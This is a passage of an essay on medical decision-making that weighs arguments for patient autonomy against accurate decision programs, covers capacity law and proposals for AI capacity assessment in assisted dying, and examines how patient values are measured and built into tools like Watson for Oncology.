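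He is unsure whether anyone should build a machine that could. It might be useful where no person is available to decide and a random pick seems wrong. But a system that can rewrite its own objectives might adopt dangerous ones, its decisions would be harder to explain, and perhaps people should keep making some trade-offs whatever machines can do. The lung cancer patient could also still be torn after a machine resolved the choice by revising its own priorities.

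## Why should the patient decide?

When neither option is better for the patient, there is no right answer for anyone else to find, which is one reason to let her choose. That reason doesn't apply when one option is better and a doctor or a program knows which. Defenders of patient choice often argue that no outsider can know what is best for another person. A separate argument is that the patient has the right to choose even if an outsider could know.

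The claim about knowledge is false in Mr Johnson's case, since his doctor can see that a toe isn't worth dying for. But few people would conclude from this that the surgeon may hold him down and operate.

Anyone who relies on the claim about knowledge alone must give it up once a program judges well enough. Imagining such a program is therefore a good way to test the main arguments for leaving the choice to the patient. Suppose that of 100 people offered docetaxel, 80 would choose the option that is better for them, while the program would pick the better option for 90. (These are made-up figures, and they leave out patients whose options are on a par.)

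### People usually know their own good best

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, Mill wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can. Outsiders who overrule them must rely on "general presumptions", which may be false and, even when true, may not fit the person.

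This is a good objection to a protocol that gives everyone docetaxel, but a much weaker one to a program that has read a patient's records, talked with her at length and compared her with thousands of others. If the hospital followed the program in all 100 cases, ten more people would get the option better for them, and Mill's point about knowledge would favour the program.

That still wouldn't justify compulsion. Mill thought others could advise a person, and even press their advice on him, as long as he remained "the final judge". Some of the patients who would have chosen badly would change their minds after hearing the program's recommendation. The program's accuracy is therefore a strong reason to show patients its advice, but a weaker reason to overrule those who still refuse.

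Mill also thought that people develop their judgment by using it, so they need the freedom to make even foolish choices. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983) called this the "moral muscles argument" in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*. A program, however accurate, couldn't do this practice for the patient. But the benefit builds over a lifetime, so the argument is stronger for a 30-year-old with diabetes, who has decades of medical decisions ahead, than for someone with a few months to live.

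### Each person is sovereign over their own body

Mill called the individual "sovereign" over body and mind, and Feinberg developed the comparison with a sovereign state. A country does not lose authority over its territory because a neighbour could govern it better. Feinberg thinks people have similar authority over their bodies and the major decisions of their lives. This authority doesn't come in degrees. A foreign fishing boat can violate a country's sovereignty just as a squadron of jets over its capital can, although the jets are more serious.

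Feinberg describes four ways a person's right to decide could relate to that person's good. They have different implications for the accurate program.

| How the right to decide relates to the patient's good | Who should decide if the program knows better |
|---|---|
| The right exists only because using it usually serves her good | The program |
| The right serves her good, and interference always does more harm than it prevents | The patient |
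| The right is basic and outranks her good | The patient |
| The right and her good are both basic, and neither always outranks the other | It depends on how bad her mistake would be |

Mill showed that interference always does some harm, but Feinberg denies that Mill showed the harm always outweighs the benefit. Feinberg instead holds that a person's right to self-rule outranks that person's own good. He asks readers to imagine that someone has overruled them. They would welcome the correction if the dispute were about a fact, such as whether chemotherapy could cure them, but not if someone else's values replaced their own in deciding which risks are worth taking. People also sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own good, as a mother might refuse an expensive treatment to leave money to her children. Feinberg concludes that self-rule requires a right to make mistakes.

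On this view, the program's better record doesn't affect who should decide. Some people will then have worse lives than they could have had, and not everyone finds that acceptable. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson considers Feinberg's arguments the best available against overruling people for their own good, but concludes that they fail. Feinberg concedes that he can't prove people are sovereign and can only show that the idea fits attitudes most people already have about their own lives.

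Sovereignty is all-or-nothing, which is awkward for anyone who supports seat-belt laws. Feinberg suggests that such a person should place trivial choices outside the protected domain instead of calling the laws small violations. The decision whether to spend one's last months on chemotherapy would surely fall inside that domain, wherever its boundary was drawn.

### A death that fits the life

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that we respect people's right to make choices they themselves know are bad for them. He therefore did not think autonomy rested on people knowing their own interests best.

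Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes a life good as a whole. Many people want their death to fit the convictions they have lived by. One patient would feel she had betrayed herself by giving up early, and another by being kept alive on machines. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets each of them shape her life according to her own character.

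A program that assessed a patient's comfort perfectly could still lead to a death that contradicted her convictions. A program that also accounted for those convictions would pose a harder problem for Dworkin. A woman who has said for years that she wants to die at home may panic and ask for another round of chemotherapy. Following the program's recommendation might then give her a death more consistent with her convictions than granting her request would. Dworkin answers that autonomy protects a general ability to run one's own life, which includes acting out of weakness. That seems right while she can still reconsider, because she isn't living by her convictions if the hospital imposes them on her.

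### Reasonable people will go on disagreeing

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls expected reasonable people to disagree about how to live for as long as they are free. The evidence is complex, and people weigh it differently, partly because they have had different lives. Rawls called these sources of disagreement the "burdens of judgment". Because state power belongs to all citizens, he thought the state should use it on fundamental matters only on grounds that all of them could reasonably accept.

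A program's accuracy about what is good for a patient depends on the standard used to measure it. A devout patient has no reason to be impressed by a program that is right in 90 cases out of 100 by a standard that ignores her religion. Rawls's argument therefore still holds when programs become more accurate, but it doesn't cover every program. If the state used a program that applied each patient's own values, it would not be imposing a single view of the good. A patient who objected to that program would need Feinberg's argument or Dworkin's. Rawls was also writing about state power, so his argument applies more clearly to a law or a public health service's protocol than to a private company's app.

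In *Privacy and Limited Democracy*, Engelhardt (2009) starts from a similar premise, that nobody can settle such disputes without assuming part of what is in dispute, and applies it to the right to be left alone by government. Courts don't always accept this kind of reasoning. In 1997 the US Supreme Court unanimously declined to recognise a right to assistance in dying, although six philosophers, including Rawls and Dworkin, had urged it to do so.

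### Who is able to choose?

All these arguments are about people who can make the decision in question. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for this. A patient lacks capacity if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate her choice. As Trixonline's *The mental capacity assessment* explains, the assessor must also find that the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain.

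The assessor must presume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise, and must try to help her decide before concluding that she can't. Under the Act, nobody lacks capacity merely because they make an unwise decision, a rule very close to Feinberg's right to make mistakes. In *King's College Hospital v C* (2015), a woman who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt refused dialysis, although her doctors thought she would probably recover if she had it. She valued youth and glamour and did not want to grow old without them. The judge accepted that many people would consider her decision unwise or even immoral, but found that she had capacity and could refuse.

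The rule still allows an assessor's own values to affect the finding. An assessor who thinks a decision is foolish can't treat that as proof of incapacity, but can report that the patient failed to weigh the information. The review *Assessment of decisional capacity* describes a widely used definition of capacity from Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, in which a patient must understand the information, appreciate that it applies to her, weigh the options and express a choice. A doctor can check understanding by asking her to explain docetaxel's risks in her own words. The doctor can't similarly check whether she gave those risks enough weight, because how much is enough depends on her values.

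Capacity does not guarantee that a patient's choice is their own. A woman who gives in to insistent relatives may easily pass a capacity test, because family pressure is not an impairment of the mind.

### Could a program test capacity?

A program that tested patients' capacity would affect who decides, even if it didn't recommend any treatment. The idea has caused the most argument in assisted dying. Doctors usually assess an adult's capacity formally only if they have reason to doubt it, but according to the same review, people often call for assessing everyone who requests assisted suicide.

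Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor who campaigns for assisted dying, wants software to make this assessment. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026) describes his proposal for an on-screen avatar that would question the person and judge their capacity. Anyone who passed would have access to his assisted-suicide device for 24 hours. Nitschke says early versions of the software work, but nobody has independently validated them. For now, he hopes to use them alongside psychiatrists, though he told Farrant that he hadn't found any who liked the idea.

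The assisted dying bill for England and Wales used the capacity test from the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) notes that this also brought in the duty to help people decide. Some members of the House of Lords wanted a stricter test, and UK Parliament's *Eighth Marshalled List of Amendments* contains several attempts to create one, including an amendment that would have removed the presumption of capacity. Amendment 66, from Baroness Coffey, would have barred AI from carrying out "any functions" under the bill.

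The Lords debated the ban on 30 January 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Baroness O'Loan and Baroness Coffey* (2026), O'Loan warned that nothing in the bill would stop a device from using AI to verify capacity at the final moment. She also said that someone had proposed using AI to end patients' lives in the Netherlands if doctors there were unwilling, but she did not say who.

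Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, agreed that only doctors and the review panel should make the decisions but doubted that the bill needed to say so. Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026) records his argument that people who failed in their duties under the bill could go to prison, while a machine could not. According to the Westminster Brief transcript, the government objected that the ban could make the law unworkable, because it might become impossible to separate AI from the health service's other systems. Coffey, who had called her amendment blunt, withdrew it.

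The bill then stalled in the Lords. *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the House of Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270 in September. Parliament has therefore neither legalised assisted dying in England and Wales nor adopted Coffey's ban.

O'Loan argued that AI is badly equipped to notice body language and subtle coercion. That may be true, but she also cited evidence that doctors suspect only 5% of cases of elder abuse, which suggests that human assessors may also miss many signs of it. Baroness Berridge raised a more specific problem, that people could learn from online videos how to pass an automated test.

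Nitschke's main complaint about psychiatrists is that they disagree about the same patient. A program could be more consistent, but someone would still need a standard for judging its answers. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, tested language models on written cases and used the recommendations of a Turkish medical board as the standard. Agreement with a board would show that a model can reproduce the board's judgments, including any tendency to mistake an unwise decision for a sign of incapacity. A test that produced a score would also need a pass mark. As with the mammogram, choosing one means weighing the risk of overriding a capable person's decision against the risk of letting an incapable person die.

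### Families that decide together

Many people don't expect to make such decisions alone. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. When asked who should decide about life support, 65% of European Americans, 60% of African Americans, 41% of Mexican Americans and 28% of Korean Americans said the patient. The Korean and Mexican Americans tended to think the family should decide.

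Philosophers who defend relational autonomy argue that people learn to run their own lives through their relationships and continue to depend on those relationships. Feinberg's comparison of a person to a territory fits this view badly, but his conclusion does not require anyone to decide alone. A woman who asks her son to choose her treatment is using her authority to decide.

The survey doesn't justify assuming from a patient's background that she wants her family to decide. A hospital that let families decide for all Korean Americans would go against the views of more than a quarter of those surveyed. Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking each patient whether she wants to receive the information and decide herself or leave both to her family.

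Knowing what to do is harder when relatives ask a doctor not to tell the patient she has cancer, because she can't hand over a decision she doesn't know exists. The doctor can reduce this problem by asking her, before the test results arrive, how much she wants to know and who else should hear the results.

### Wishes shaped by deprivation

People who have had little may learn to want little, and philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen cites a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. The widows were very unlikely to have been that much healthier. If a woman in their position declined treatment, a doctor who simply accepted her answer might be adding to the neglect that had led her to expect so little.

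Serious illness can shape wishes too. The psychiatrist Charlotte Wilson Jones (2026), in *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death*, writes that dying patients may feel hopeless or believe they are a burden, and that these feelings can change dramatically while the disease stays the same. Estimates of major depression among terminally ill people range from 25% to 77%, so it is unclear how common it is.

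Sometimes the pressure comes from the law. In the January debate, Lord Harper raised the case of people with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. The disease killed 2,218 people in Britain in 2023, and families can often claim damages from the patient's former employer. Under the bill as drafted, a family would probably have lost that claim if the patient chose an assisted death, so some patients might have endured more suffering to protect it.

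In cases like these, the best response is usually to change the circumstances and ask the patient again. Doctors can treat the depression, a health service can arrange care at home, and Parliament can correct the compensation rule. Overruling the patient would leave the deprivation in place and take away her say. Some deprivation can't be put right in the time she has left. Respecting her choice is then less satisfying, but it's not clear that anyone else has a better claim to make it.

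A program trained on past choices could easily make the problem worse. Suppose people from a poor town often refuse docetaxel because they can't afford the journey to the clinic. The program might treat these refusals as a preference for comfort over longer life and recommend palliative care alone to the next patient from the same town, even if she could afford the journey.

### Patients who would rather not choose

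Healthy people may overestimate how much they would want to decide. *Decision Making During Serious Illness* (Degner and Sloan, 1992) found that 64% of the public thought they would want to select their own treatment if they developed cancer, but 59% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted their doctors to decide.

Patients who prefer to leave the final decision to their doctor may still want a say. In *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (2005), Levinson, Kao and colleagues reported that 52% of American adults preferred to leave final decisions to their doctor, but 96% wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion.

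Patients have the authority to decide, but they have no duty to use it. Feinberg imagines people dragged against their will from a police state into a democracy. They have more freedom afterwards, but whoever dragged them has still violated their autonomy. Similarly, a doctor who forces a frightened patient to work through every option is overruling her for her own good. Even under *Montgomery*, a patient may tell the doctor that she doesn't want to hear about the risks.

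### Can a patient hand the choice to an algorithm?

If a patient may leave the choice to her doctor or her son, it is hard to see why she could never leave it to a program. Feinberg goes much further and argues that if Canada's parliament voted to join the United States, other countries would violate Canada's sovereignty by preventing it, and that a person may likewise give up future freedom, even permanently. Mill rejected the extreme case and thought nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery.

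Delegating one treatment decision is far less drastic. It is more like a state granting home rule to a region. Feinberg distinguishes this from giving up sovereignty because the state can take the power back. Similarly, a patient could let a program choose docetaxel and still refuse the next infusion three weeks later. She couldn't take back the decision after an assisted death, which is a strong reason to require her own confirmation just before it, whatever she has delegated earlier.

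She also needs to know what she is delegating. Suppose the program sets *q*, the worth of a month on docetaxel, at 0.8 for everyone. A patient who would set it at 0.5 may think she is delegating only arithmetic, when she is accepting someone else's view of how bad chemotherapy is. She doesn't have to understand the calculation, but someone should tell her whose values it uses and whether they favor chemotherapy. Levinson's results suggest that most people would want to be asked for their own values.

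The doctor keeps some responsibility whatever the patient delegates. The patient can let a program choose between docetaxel and palliative care alone, but the doctor must still make sure that both options are reasonable for her and that she has the capacity to delegate.

English law limits how long a patient can delegate treatment decisions to software. She can appoint someone to decide for her after she loses capacity, but the appointee must be an adult human, so she can't appoint software. If a hospital runs every patient's choice through a program without telling them, those patients have not delegated their decisions.

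## Can a patient's values be measured and put into a calculation?

A program that is set to count every month on chemotherapy as 0.8 of a comfortable month will give bad advice to a patient who would count it as 0.5. The obvious remedy is to use each patient's own figure. This is the best reply that defenders of formalisation have to their critics, because it accepts the critics' main point. The patient supplies the values, and the rule is only there to prevent people from forgetting them or getting the sums wrong. But this works only if someone can measure her values well enough to calculate with them.

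### How to put a number on a state of health

The standard gamble comes from decision theory. The patient imagines living with some problem, such as constant nausea, for the rest of her life. She can accept the problem or take a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies *p* until she has no preference between the two. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the treatment's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. A patient who is indifferent at *p* = 0.85 therefore gives life with nausea a utility of 0.85.

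The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. *Decision Analysis Using Individual Patient Preferences to Determine Optimal Treatment* (Sommers, Beard and colleagues, 2007) used it with 156 men who had early prostate cancer. Each man imagined having ten years to live in excellent health apart from one problem, such as leaking urine, and said how much of that time he would give up to be rid of it. For a man who would give up 18 months, the weight is (10 − 1.5) / 10 = 0.85. Silvestri's interviews about chemotherapy used a roughly similar method, asking how much extra life would make up for the side effects.

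A discrete-choice experiment estimates people's values from their choices, without asking them for numbers. People choose between pairs of imaginary treatments, such as 11 months with severe side effects and 8 months with mild ones, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature counted in their choices. Suppose that, for one person, each month adds one point and severe side effects subtract four. That person would give up as many as four months to avoid severe side effects, and would choose the 8 months, which score 8, over the 11 months, which score 7. *Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, a discrete-choice experiment on prostate cancer that has spread, found that individuals weighed the benefits and harms of treatment differently, and concluded that doctors should explicitly take each patient's preferences into account.

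Multiplying a weight by a length of time gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Four years at a weight of 0.5 make two QALYs, the same as two years in full health. Health services use average weights to compare what different treatments achieve for their money, but the same arithmetic can compare the options for one patient using her own weights. (It assumes that her ranking of them is complete, so even a patient who is torn will get a winner.)

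### Five patients and one rule

Suppose that patients with an advanced cancer live 11 months with chemotherapy and 8 months with comfort care alone, and that five of them put different values on a month of chemotherapy. The two options come out equal for a patient who values a month of chemotherapy at 8/11, or about 0.73, of a month of comfort care.

| Value of a month on chemotherapy | Chemotherapy, in comfortable months | Comfort care | Better option for this patient |
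|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 8 | Chemotherapy, by 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 8 | Chemotherapy, by 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 8.25 | 8 | Chemotherapy, by 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 8 | Comfort care, by 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 8 | Comfort care, by 3.6 |
| Average: 0.69 | 7.59 | 8 | Comfort care, by 0.41 |

If a panel had to choose one treatment for all five patients by the average score, it would choose comfort care, even though three of them do better with chemotherapy. A majority vote would put everyone on chemotherapy and lower the average from 8 to 7.59, because the two patients who dislike chemotherapy lose more than the other three gain. If each patient instead gets the option that is better by her own weight, the average rises to (9.9 + 8.8 + 8.25 + 8 + 8) / 5 = 8.59.

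Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, call this kind of gain, here 0.59 of a month, the expected value of individualized care. It equals E[max *U*] − max E[*U*], where *U* is the utility of a treatment for a patient, E is the average over patients and max is the maximum over treatments. The first term is the average utility when each patient gets the treatment that is best for them, here 8.59. The second is the highest average utility when all patients get the same treatment, here 8. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the same treatment is best for everyone. If all five weights lay between 0.75 and 0.9, asking the patients would add nothing, and GRADE's strong recommendation would be appropriate.

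Averaging across patients also assumes that a comfortable month is worth as much to one person as to another, which advice to a single patient doesn't need to assume.

Basu and Meltzer estimate that choosing each man's treatment by his own preferences would be worth about $70 million a year for 65-year-old American men with prostate cancer, compared with $0.7 million for identifying the treatment that is most cost-effective on average. Doctors who ask patients what they want already achieve part of the potential $70 million gain, and Basu and Meltzer recommend that later studies account for this. That gain also nearly disappears if insurance covers the difference in cost between treatments, because a man who pays nothing extra has no reason to refuse a treatment he slightly prefers, even if it costs far more than the improvement is worth.

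Heath and Pechlivanoglou (2022) explain in *Prioritizing Research in an Era of Personalized Medicine* that this calculation treats patients as identical except for their preferences, so it leaves out differences in how well a treatment works from one patient to the next. This simplification isolates the gain from accounting for preferences, which is fairly easy to achieve. Finding out how much a patient minds the side effects may take one conversation, whereas finding a marker for the one lung cancer patient in ten whose tumours will shrink on docetaxel could take years of research.

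### A calculation with real patients

Sommers and colleagues put their 156 men's answers into a model of four treatments: surgery, external radiation, brachytherapy (radioactive seeds placed in the prostate) and watchful waiting. The men's weights varied widely. The average weight for life with prostate cancer that had spread was 0.65, but a tenth of the men gave it 0.2 or less and at least a tenth gave it 1.0. For 30% of the men, the best treatment differed from the best one for a man with the same age and tumour but average preferences. These men would each have lost about a month and a half of perfect health if their treatment had been chosen using average preferences.

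Preferences mattered more for some patients than for others. For a 60-year-old with a medium-risk tumour and average preferences, surgery added 1.4 QALYs compared with watchful waiting, and external radiation added 1.7. No one's answers made watchful waiting the better choice in such a case. For men with low-risk tumours and for men over 75, the best treatment depended on their answers. A clinic short of time could use such a model to decide which patients most need a long conversation about their preferences.

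Even this model's designers made some value judgments themselves. For every man, the model counted the pain and inconvenience of surgery as equal to losing two weeks of life. It also discounted the future by 3% a year, so a year of life soon counted for more than a year later on. Watchful waiting did better with a higher discount rate, and surgery and external radiation did better with a lower one. When the researchers assumed that worry about an untreated cancer reduced a man's quality of life by 10%, watchful waiting came out worse for the man with average preferences at every age and level of risk. How much a man worries and how much he cares about the distant future are surely among his values, but the model used the same figures for everyone.

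### Different questions, different answers

Using a patient's own weight helps her only if the weight is roughly right. Elkin, Cowen and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Assessment Method Affects Decision-Analytic Recommendations*, measured the preferences of 63 men in more than one way and put each set of answers into the same prostate cancer model, which chose between surgery and watchful waiting. The methods included the time trade-off and a mathematically adjusted rating scale, on which people mark how good or bad a state would be. These two methods led to different recommendations for between 21% and 52% of the men, compared with the 50% expected if each recommendation were chosen at random.

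The questionnaire's effect on the recommended treatment is a serious problem for the reply to the critics. Sommers and colleagues found that average preferences pointed to the wrong treatment for 30% of men. If changing the questionnaire alters the recommendation just as often, using a man's own badly measured preferences might serve him no better than using the average.

The methods disagree partly because each measures something besides the state of health. The standard gamble also reflects how a patient feels about risking immediate death, which the lung cancer patients in McNeil and colleagues' 1978 interviews were very reluctant to do. The time trade-off also reflects how much she cares about distant years. A patient might take the gamble only with at least an 80% chance of full health, but give up three and a half years out of ten to be rid of the same side effects. Her weight would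 then be 0.8 by the standard gamble and 0.65 by the time trade-off. If the choice is between 11 months with chemotherapy and 8 with comfort care, 0.8 favours chemotherapy (8.8 against 8) and 0.65 favours comfort care (7.15 against 8).

Some answers are hard to interpret. In the Boston survey, 26 of the 156 men would not give up any time to avoid any of the problems described, including the bone pain and weakness caused by cancer that had spread. Some may have wanted to live as long as possible whatever the side effects, and others may have balked at bargaining with years of life. Both kinds of men would have a weight of 1.0 in the model.

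People's treatment choices also depend on whether the same risk is worded as a 90% chance of surviving an operation or a 10% chance of dying from it. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) tested this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* with 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors. Everyone imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when they were told the chance of living than when they were told the chance of dying.

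Surgery also became more attractive when the researchers named the two treatments instead of presenting the figures alone. This effect is less clearly a mistake, since someone who hears the word "surgery" may know things about it that the figures leave out. But no patient could justify choosing differently just because survival rates were restated as death rates, since both give the same information.

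The way a form is set out can influence patients' answers even when the facts stay the same. An advance directive records the care a person wants if they later become unable to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients a directive with comfort-oriented care already ticked, one with life-extending care ticked, or one with nothing ticked. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 61% of patients chose comfort when nothing was ticked, and 77% kept it when it was the default. When life extension was the default, 57% kept it.

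These figures also give a rough estimate of how many patients had firm preferences. About 23% rejected the comfort default and 43% rejected the life-extension default. If the groups were alike and a default never drives people away from the option it selects, about two-thirds of the patients would have overridden a default they disliked, and the remaining third would have accepted either default. The groups were small, so the true share could be quite different.

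### Values that change

A measurement can also go out of date. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among people who were seriously ill than among older people who were not, and a wish to refuse treatment was more stable than a wish to have it. An old answer is better than nothing, but a program that relied on one could easily be wrong about a large minority of patients. While patients can still answer, asking them again before each major decision would avoid most of these errors.

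Disability raises a harder problem, because people who live with one often rate their lives higher than others expect. In a 1999 study by the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger, more than half of the people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Heath and Pechlivanoglou note that calculations of the value of individualized care assume that treatment does not change how a patient values a given state of health. This assumption is often doubtful for an operation with lasting effects. Suppose a woman needs surgery that would take away her natural voice. Before the operation she rates life without her voice at 0.5, but two years afterward she would rate it at 0.8. She might refuse the operation based on her first rating, even though she would later be glad to have had it.

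Neither figure is obviously the right one. The later figure has experience behind it, but she may also have learned to expect less, as the widows near Calcutta seem to have done. Or she may have come to care about different things, in which case both figures were accurate when she gave them. The person who has to decide is the woman before the operation, and the best that anyone can do for her is to let her hear from people who already live without their voices. She may still refuse. Telling her that she would get used to it is good advice, but it isn't a reason to operate against her will. (Adaptation is less of a worry with docetaxel, since most patients have too little time left to get used to much.)

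### Bad measurement, or nothing to measure?

Two explanations fit much of this evidence. A patient may have a settled view that each method distorts in its own way, or she may have no view until somebody asks, in which case the question helps to create her answer. Halpern leans towards the second explanation for end-of-life care, concluding in Medical Xpress' *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directives, study shows* (2013) that many patients "do not hold deep-seated preferences". Better questionnaires would measure a patient's preferences more accurately only if she already had them.

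Showing a patient both versions of the question is a fairly good test of whether her preference is stable. If she chose surgery after hearing that 90% of patients survive it, her doctor can tell her that 10% die and let her reconsider. If she settles on an answer and gives the same one a week later, it can be used in the calculation, even if she has only just formed that view. If she keeps switching, any exact weight given to her preference is misleading.

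The one-third of Halpern's patients who would have accepted either box as the default may include people who had not thought about the question, people who did not care, and people who were torn between two reasonable options. A torn patient who goes along with a default is not necessarily making a mistake, but a hospital would be wrong to treat the ticked box, years later, as evidence of a deep conviction.

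Framing also affects conversations between doctors and patients, so it isn't enough reason to abandon questionnaires. A doctor who tells a patient that most people come through an operation well has chosen a frame, and the 424 doctors in the 1982 study were influenced by framing, as the patients were. Nobody records the doctor's wording or tests whether the patient would have chosen differently had it changed. Researchers can at least compare two versions of a questionnaire and discard the worse one.

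The evidence does count strongly against treating a weight as exact. Suppose that each of the five patients' weights could be out by 0.1 in either direction. The patient at 0.9 should still have chemotherapy, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 should still have comfort care. But the ranges for the patients at 0.8 and 0.75 include the break-even point of 0.73, so the calculation can't settle which treatment is better for them. Errors near the break-even point also do the least harm. If the patient at 0.8 should really have been at 0.7, she would lose only 0.3 of a comfortable month by taking chemotherapy. A program that gave three of the patients firm advice and described the choice as close for the other two would reflect this uncertainty better than one that gave all five a recommendation to two decimal places.

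### The argument over Watson for Oncology

In 2019 the Journal of Medical Ethics published a debate about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments for doctors without any input on patients' values. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it combined their guidance with the patient's records and hundreds of journals and textbooks. It listed recommended treatments in green, ones to consider in amber and ones it did not recommend in red. IBM sold its health data business in 2022, but the debate applies to any program that ranks treatments.

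Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist in Melbourne, argued in *Computer knows best?* that Watson's ranking served a single value, living as long as possible, whatever the patient wanted. It also gave doctors and patients no hint that the ranking involved values, so they could easily take the top treatment for the correct one. (The statistic behind the ranking was disease-free survival, which measures time without the cancer coming back. A treatment can lengthen that without lengthening life, so even the choice of statistic was a value judgment.)

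The patient and her doctor can bring in her values when they discuss Watson's list, but McDougall thinks that is too late, because she is then reacting to a ranking that somebody else's values produced. A patient who wants comfort has to explain why she is turning down a green treatment. McDougall instead called for value-flexible systems, whose rankings change with the patient's values. A value-flexible Watson would rank chemotherapy first for the patient at 0.9 and comfort care first for the patient at 0.4. This goes further than value-sensitive design, an older approach that has mostly dealt with values a whole community shares.

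One of Di Nucci's three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. Di Nucci says AI imitates human abilities, while machine learning does calculations on a scale no human could manage. He thinks calling Watson "AI" makes it sound more threatening than it is. This objection doesn't affect McDougall's argument much, because a paper scorecard that ranked treatments only by survival would have the same fault.

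Another objection is that McDougall underestimates how personal such systems could become. Di Nucci argues that, with enough data, they could take account of patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. That may well be true, but McDougall was criticising what Watson actually did. Di Nucci also accepts that Watson must take personal values into account, which is most of what McDougall wanted.

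The remaining objection, the strongest of the three, is that Watson only advised, and the doctor and patient still decided. Di Nucci holds that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision but not in producing the evidence for it. He adds, correctly, that any worry about steering patients applies to human doctors too. But a ranking of treatments is more than evidence, because it includes a judgement about what a month on chemotherapy is worth. If doctors also rank options by their own values, Watson may have been no worse than they were, but that does little to justify either.

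Di Nucci ends with a different worry, that including patients' values could make the advice "opaque and also not purely medical". This is hard to reconcile with his praise for personalisation, but the worry is justified. A doctor who sees only "comfort care recommended" can't tell whether the program gave that advice because chemotherapy would probably fail or because the patient hates the side effects. If her values later change, the doctor may not realise that the advice should change too.

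A program can avoid this by showing its working. It could display 11 months against 8, then the patient's weight of 0.6, then the result of 6.6 against 8, and let her change the 0.6 to see how the result changes. Any doctor can then check the medical part of the advice. Showing the working is easy with a simple formula but much harder with a language model, which may take account of a patient's values without producing a weight she can inspect.

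McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, rejected Di Nucci's description of her argument as apocalyptic and repeated that systems like Watson bring opportunities for shared decision making as well as risks. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, used the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns how a person reaches a decision, and practical autonomy, which concerns whether she can act on it. They argued that the way Watson presented its results could affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produced its knowledge could affect practical autonomy. For example, a red label on comfort care might mislead a patient about how reasonable it is, and a program that had learned only from hospitals offering chemotherapy might never list comfort care.

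Debrabander and Mertes also suggested a way to test such effects. Researchers who study decision aids already measure value congruence, the extent to which people choose the option that fits what they say matters to them. A trial could use the same measure to test whether patients choose more in line with their values with a program like Watson or without it, which makes this a better question than whether the program counts as a threat.

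### Do decision aids bring choices closer to values?

Trials have tested whether decision aids, such as booklets, videos and websites, help people make choices that match their values. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as people with usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. For example, if 40 people in 100 would do so with usual care, about 70 would with an aid.

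Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in that result. The figure comes from just 21 of the 209 trials in Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, because few of them measured this outcome. The outcome also combines being informed with choosing in line with one's values, so some of the improvement may come from people knowing more. The evidence on knowledge is stronger. Decision aids raised scores by about 12 points out of 100, and people were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They did not change how many people regretted their decision. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half.

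Most decision aids leave the weighing to the patient, so these results do not show that a calculation helps. *Clarifying Values* reviewed 33 articles on exercises that help people work out what matters to them, and found that the exercises reduced the share of choices that went against people's values by 4 percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis, a weighted sum that uses each person's own weights, did better than the other methods. This result is the most direct support for putting values into a calculation, but it may overstate the method's benefit. If a program uses a person's ratings to work out which option fits her and shows her the result, she is likely to choose in line with those ratings, whether or not they reflect her values well.

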